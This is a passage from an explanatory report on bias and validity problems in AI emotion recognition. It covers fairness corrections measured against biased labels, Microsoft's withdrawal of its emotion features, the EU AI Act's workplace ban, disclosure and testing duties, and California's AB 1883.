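Most of these methods treat the raters' labels as correct. In the earlier example, raters judged 100 ambiguous faces from each of two groups and labelled 60 in group A and 40 in group B as angry. Suppose that 50 faces in each group really show anger, and that the raters labelled ten calm faces in group A as angry and missed ten angry faces in group B. The table shows how two models score against the raters' labels, one that copies the raters and one that identifies the angry faces correctly.

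| | Copies the raters | Identifies the right faces |
|---|---|---|
| Called angry, A and B | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 100% and 100% | 83% and 100% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 0% and 0% | 0% and 17% |

The biased model satisfies equalized odds, while the unbiased one has two gaps of 17 points. Penalizing those gaps would push the unbiased model towards the raters' bias.

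Rebalancing doesn't solve this either. A developer could randomly discard 20 of the faces labelled angry in group A and 20 of those labelled calm in group B, leaving 40 with each label in each group. Cramér's V would fall to zero. But about seven of the 40 faces labelled angry in group A would still actually be calm, and about seven of the 40 labelled calm in group B would actually be angry, so the model could learn to label faces as angry more readily in group A.

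Demographic parity doesn't use the labels. It favours predicting anger at the same rate in each group, which is right here only because the groups really are equally angry. It would impose equal rates even if the groups differed. A developer needs evidence from outside the labels to know whether they do. Chen and Joo found such evidence in action units, at least for smiles. None of the methods described here has an equivalent for tone of voice.

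### Fairer scores of a doubtful quantity

Researchers who build these corrections are motivated by the harm that unequal systems do. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues give the example of mental health monitoring, where software that recognises men's emotions less well could delay help for them. Because organisations already use affect recognition, narrowing the gap between groups would spare some people a wrong score now. These researchers also don't assume that the emotion categories are sound. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that six or seven basic emotions can't explain the full range of facial expressions.

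Others argue that making an unsound inference fairer does not fix it, because it is disputed whether faces reliably reveal feelings. In the earlier example of scowling, 60% of the people who scowled in group A were calm. If every group were like group A, software that reported anger at each scowl would have the same true and false positive rates for every group and still be wrong about 60% of the people it flagged. A method that only closes gaps between groups could not lower that figure, because there would be no gap to close. An auditor could truthfully certify the software as fair, and an employer could easily take the certificate as evidence that the scores are right. Lin and colleagues make the related concession in their survey that a system that performs equally well for every group may still perpetuate stereotypes.

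Which side is right depends largely on how the score is used. If call centre staff use it to learn how customers are likely to hear them, perceived emotion is the right target, and closing a gap in error rates between groups improves the product. If an employer uses it to judge what an applicant feels, the employer first needs evidence that the score tracks feelings, which equal error rates don't provide. Some lawmakers have banned uses of the second kind rather than rely on better models.

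## Withdrawals, bans and disclosure rules

Microsoft stopped selling emotion scores before lawmakers in Europe or California banned them. In June 2022 Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, announced that Microsoft would retire the features of its Face service that were supposed to infer emotional states, and those that estimated gender, age and some other attributes. She wrote that experts had noted the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, questioned whether the inferences hold across uses, regions and demographic groups, and raised privacy concerns. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features.

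The doubt about demographic groups is close to a concern about bias, but the announcement gave no error rates by group, so it did not show whether the racial gap that Rhue measured in 2018 still existed. Auditors can no longer test the retired feature. Microsoft kept the technology for its own accessibility products, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes people and surroundings to blind users. If the software still attributed contempt more readily to Black faces, blind users would receive those readings and could not check them by looking.

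Microsoft's withdrawal, like HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis, bound only the company that made it. Amazon's Rekognition and Google's Cloud Vision still offered emotion scores in 2025. Amazon told customers in its documentation that the scores describe how a face looks and should not be used to determine what a person feels, but it left compliance to them. General-purpose models will also name an emotion on request, so an employer who lost Microsoft's service could easily replace it.

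### The European ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the 2021 proposal for the Act did not include the ban on inferring emotions.

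In the Act's preamble, lawmakers explain that emotional expression varies between cultures, between situations and even within one person, which limits the systems' reliability, and that the systems can lead to discriminatory outcomes. They add that workers and students are in a weak position to object. The ban thus rests on objections to both the technology's validity and its bias, and it applies even to a system that treats every group alike.

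The scope of the ban depends on what counts as inferring an emotion and what counts as a workplace. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give examples.

| Use | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice or webcam | Banned |
| A call centre uses such software only for an employee's own training | Allowed if the results never reach HR and cannot affect the person's job |
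| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | Outside the ban |
| An employer reads emotions during recruitment or probation | Banned |
| Software reports the emotional tone of a team's video calls | Banned |
| An employer looks for burnout or depression among staff | Banned |
| An employer measures the stress of someone operating dangerous machines | Allowed if strictly necessary, but not for judging performance |
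| Software detects a driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile | Not emotion recognition |
| Software helps a blind or autistic employee | Allowed under the medical exception |

Going by the call centre examples, an EU employer that used Cogito as MetLife did would probably break the ban by inferring the employee's emotions, but it could still analyse the customer on the same call. The exception for training would stop a needless prompt from counting against trainees, but a supervisor who sits near them may learn their results without an official report.

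Customers' scores can also harm employees. Suppose a manager ranks staff by how often their customers sound angry, and the software falsely reports anger in 5% of calm customers from group A and 15% from group B. If all the customers are calm, the software will report anger in 7% of customers for an employee with 20% of customers from group B, and in 13% for an employee with 80%. The software infers only the customers' emotions, so the ranking may fall outside the ban. The guidelines' example of acceptable use is helping staff cope with angry customers, and they do not discuss ranking.

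The guidelines also distinguish expressions from emotions. The ban covers concluding from a smile that an employee is happy, but not observing the smile itself. This closely follows the scientific objection, since happiness can't be seen the way a smile can, but it does not remove bias. An employer could pay bonuses for smiles without inferring any emotion, and a detector like the Amazon one that Raji and colleagues tested would misjudge men more often than women.

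The ban also excludes written words, because it covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. A vendor could respond by discarding a call's audio and scoring a transcript instead. Dorn and colleagues' results for dialect-heavy tweets suggest that those scores could still be biased.

Other limits of the ban remain unsettled. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, asks whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. It also notes that the Act's definition of emotion recognition mentions both emotions and intentions, while the ban mentions only emotions. The Commission treats both as covered, but if a court disagreed, an employer might be free to predict from employees' faces which of them intend to resign.

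European privacy law restricted some emotion analysis before the AI Act's ban. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers. It fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to the bank. The reasoning behind the later ban is similar, but the ban does not cover customers, as the Hungarian decision did.

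### Notice without a measurement

The AI Act generally permits emotion recognition outside workplaces and education, but any organisation that uses such a system must clearly inform the people exposed to it, no later than the first exposure (*Article 50*, European Commission's consolidated text). Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

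A shop that reads emotion from customers' faces must therefore tell them, and so must a call centre that reads it from callers' voices. Network Rail's passengers did not know about its camera trial. They would have had a right to be told if the stations had been in the EU and the company had analysed their emotions.

Disclosing that a system is in use does not reveal whether it treats groups unequally. A caller who hears that software is analysing her voice does not learn her own score or anyone else's, and her score alone would not be enough to show bias. The article requires transparency without restricting what organisations use AI for, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. A company can therefore comply fully even if its software misreads one group three times as often as another.

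Still, people can't challenge a system they don't know about. Kaiser's nurses had to ask one another which tools were in use. If companies tell callers that their emotions are being analysed, a consumer group could at least identify those companies, ask them for error rates and recruit people to compare scores. The exception for criminal investigations prevents this kind of scrutiny for some police uses, where a false reading of anger or deception could do more harm than in a shop.

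### Testing duties that begin in December 2027

The AI Act treats emotion recognition outside the ban as high-risk. It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to prevent and correct it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

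Some systems may never have to meet the new obligations. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a model before the December 2027 date, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The exemption could discourage companies from correcting bias. A company that retrains a biased voice model to narrow the gap between groups may lose its exemption, which it would keep if it left the model alone. The law firm COBALT points out that the regulation does not define a significant change, so much depends on how authorities interpret the term. They could reduce the problem by ruling that a correction for bias does not count, though vendors might then describe other changes as corrections.

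The technical standards will determine how much the duty reveals. They would need to require evidence beyond the raters' labels, such as speakers' own reports of what they felt, as well as true positive and false positive rates for each emotion. Otherwise a provider could meet the duty by reporting only overall accuracy, measured against biased labels.

The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the high-risk category to affect systems that detect customer satisfaction in call centres. The workplace ban does not cover these systems, so the category's testing duty could eventually protect callers. Hogan Lovells also reports that, under the Commission's guidance on high-risk systems, a provider cannot avoid the category by calling the output an "angry attitude" instead of an angry emotion.

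### Permission to use sensitive data

Testing for racial bias requires knowing people's race, which the GDPR classes as sensitive data. The AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems special permission to process such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The wider permission has been available since the summer, well before the testing duties begin.

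To meet the conditions, an organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access, record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed to allow processing where "necessary", but the Council and Parliament raised this to "strictly necessary" during negotiations.

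This removes one obstacle to an audit. A bank could now ask callers about their ethnicity or a speech disability and compare the software's errors across groups, instead of guessing each caller's group from their voice. Gender and age are not among the GDPR's sensitive categories, so companies did not need this permission to look for the age gap that Wang found in facial models.

Two conditions that protect the people whose race or health is on file may also make repeated or independent audits harder. The organisation must not pass the sensitive data to other parties, which seems to rule out sending it to an outside auditor. If it deletes the data after correcting a bias, it must collect the data again to check the next version of the software.

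The regulation states that the permission does not oblige the newly included organisations to test. A company that suspects its software is biased may prefer not to test it, since a measured gap could become evidence against the company.

### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, along with a law against relying on AI to decide to fire someone (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). AB 1883, Chapter 853 of that year's statutes, sets no starting date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the default rule in California's constitution.

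The final text of AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data. It covers public and private employers. It defines a surveillance tool as almost anything, other than a human observer, that collects data on employees, including their communications. The ban therefore appears to cover emotion analysis of emails and transcripts, which the European ban leaves out.

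California's ban is narrower in another respect. The act protects "employees", whom it defines as people employed by an employer, and does not mention applicants. Software that scored the faces of job candidates, as HireVue's once did, would therefore appear to fall outside it, although the EU guidelines treat the same use as banned. An applicant in California could still bring a discrimination claim, but the employer and vendor hold the evidence of unequal treatment that the applicant would need.

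The April 2026 version of the bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, also protected independent contractors and restricted facial recognition and gait analysis. Business groups asked the legislature to remove contractors, and local governments feared that vague wording would cover security cameras and identity badges. The final act omits those provisions.

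The April version also let employers use surveillance tools for safety, but only if the tools did not infer emotions. The final act says that the ban does not prevent an employer from using a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the prohibited uses. It is unclear whether this allows a safety tool to infer emotions, though the removal of the April condition suggests that it does. If courts accept that reading, a trucking company could use a camera that looks for road rage, and the act would not stop the company from using the same scores to discipline drivers, a kind of reuse that the EU guidelines forbid.

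There is also a defence exemption for developing aircraft for the national airspace, or products and services for national security, the military, space or defence. It applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, so a defence company could not rely on it to score the voices of its customer service staff.

An employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the act does not define what counts as one violation. For a call centre with 1,000 employees who each handle 800 calls a month, the maximum penalty would be $500 if installing the software is a single violation, $500,000 if each employee counts as one, and $400 million a month if each call does.

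The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act. They can also ask a court to stop the practice and award punitive damages. An earlier version let employees sue, but the legislature removed that provision. The final penalty clause still lists employees among those who may recover the $500, but it does not explain how they would start a case. Workers may therefore depend on officials who have many other labour laws to enforce.

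Those officials would only have to show that the employer used AI to infer employees' emotions, and a product manual or a screenshot of a prompt might be enough. They would not have to prove bias, so they would avoid the obstacles that an audit involves. The European ban has the same advantage.

When a ban makes an employer switch the software off, the software's errors stop for every group, but nobody learns how large they were or whether supervisors' own judgments are fairer. To find out whether workers are better off, employers would have to compare outcomes before and after the switch, which neither ban requires.

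### The dispute over banning the technology

In its 2019 report, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called on regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives and opportunities. Its examples were choosing whom to interview or hire, pricing insurance, assessing patients' pain and judging students' performance. The institute's main reason was that the technology's scientific foundations are contested, an objection developers could not answer by equalizing error rates across groups.

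Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the institute, made a similar case in the journal *Nature* in 2021. She compared emotion recognition with the polygraph, which US agencies used for decades despite inconsistent results that harmed many people. She asked for legal protection from unproven uses in every field, including education, health care, employment and criminal justice. Her proposal would put the burden of proof on vendors and leave room for uses that pass rigorous tests. The EU's data protection authorities similarly called AI that infers emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it prohibited, with exceptions for well-specified health or research purposes.

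Some supporters of California's bill made a privacy argument that better evidence could not overcome. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told legislators that how people feel on a given day is part of "what privacy is made of". On this view, software that read every employee's feelings correctly would be worse than software that guessed, because employees could not keep any of their feelings private.

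TechNet, the California Grocers Association and other business groups told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a blanket prohibition would also ban legitimate tools, including those that detect unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help and those that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Oakland Privacy replied that other methods could do these jobs equally well.

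Many of these tools don't need to infer an emotion. Software can detect a shout from its loudness and a drowsy driver from closed eyes, and the EU's ban covers neither. A clearly drafted rule against inferring emotions has little effect on such products. A road-rage detector is harder to defend because it has to infer that a driver is angry, and the driver may be speaking loudly only to be heard over the radio.

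The argument from health and accessibility is stronger. The Commission's guidelines recognise benefits in treatment and diagnosis and allow tools that help people with autism and people who are blind or deaf. A blind person who uses the software to learn whether a colleague is smiling has chosen it and can also ask the colleague directly. This use is very different from an employer scoring the colleague and keeping the result. A ban on every use would take the tool from someone with few alternatives.

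Software used for a good purpose can still make more errors for some groups than for others. Older people and people with dysarthria are likely to receive health monitoring and treatment, and they are among the groups that the tested software read least accurately. A health service that relies on such an exception has good reason to test the product on its own patients before using it, rather than wait for the duties that begin in December 2027.
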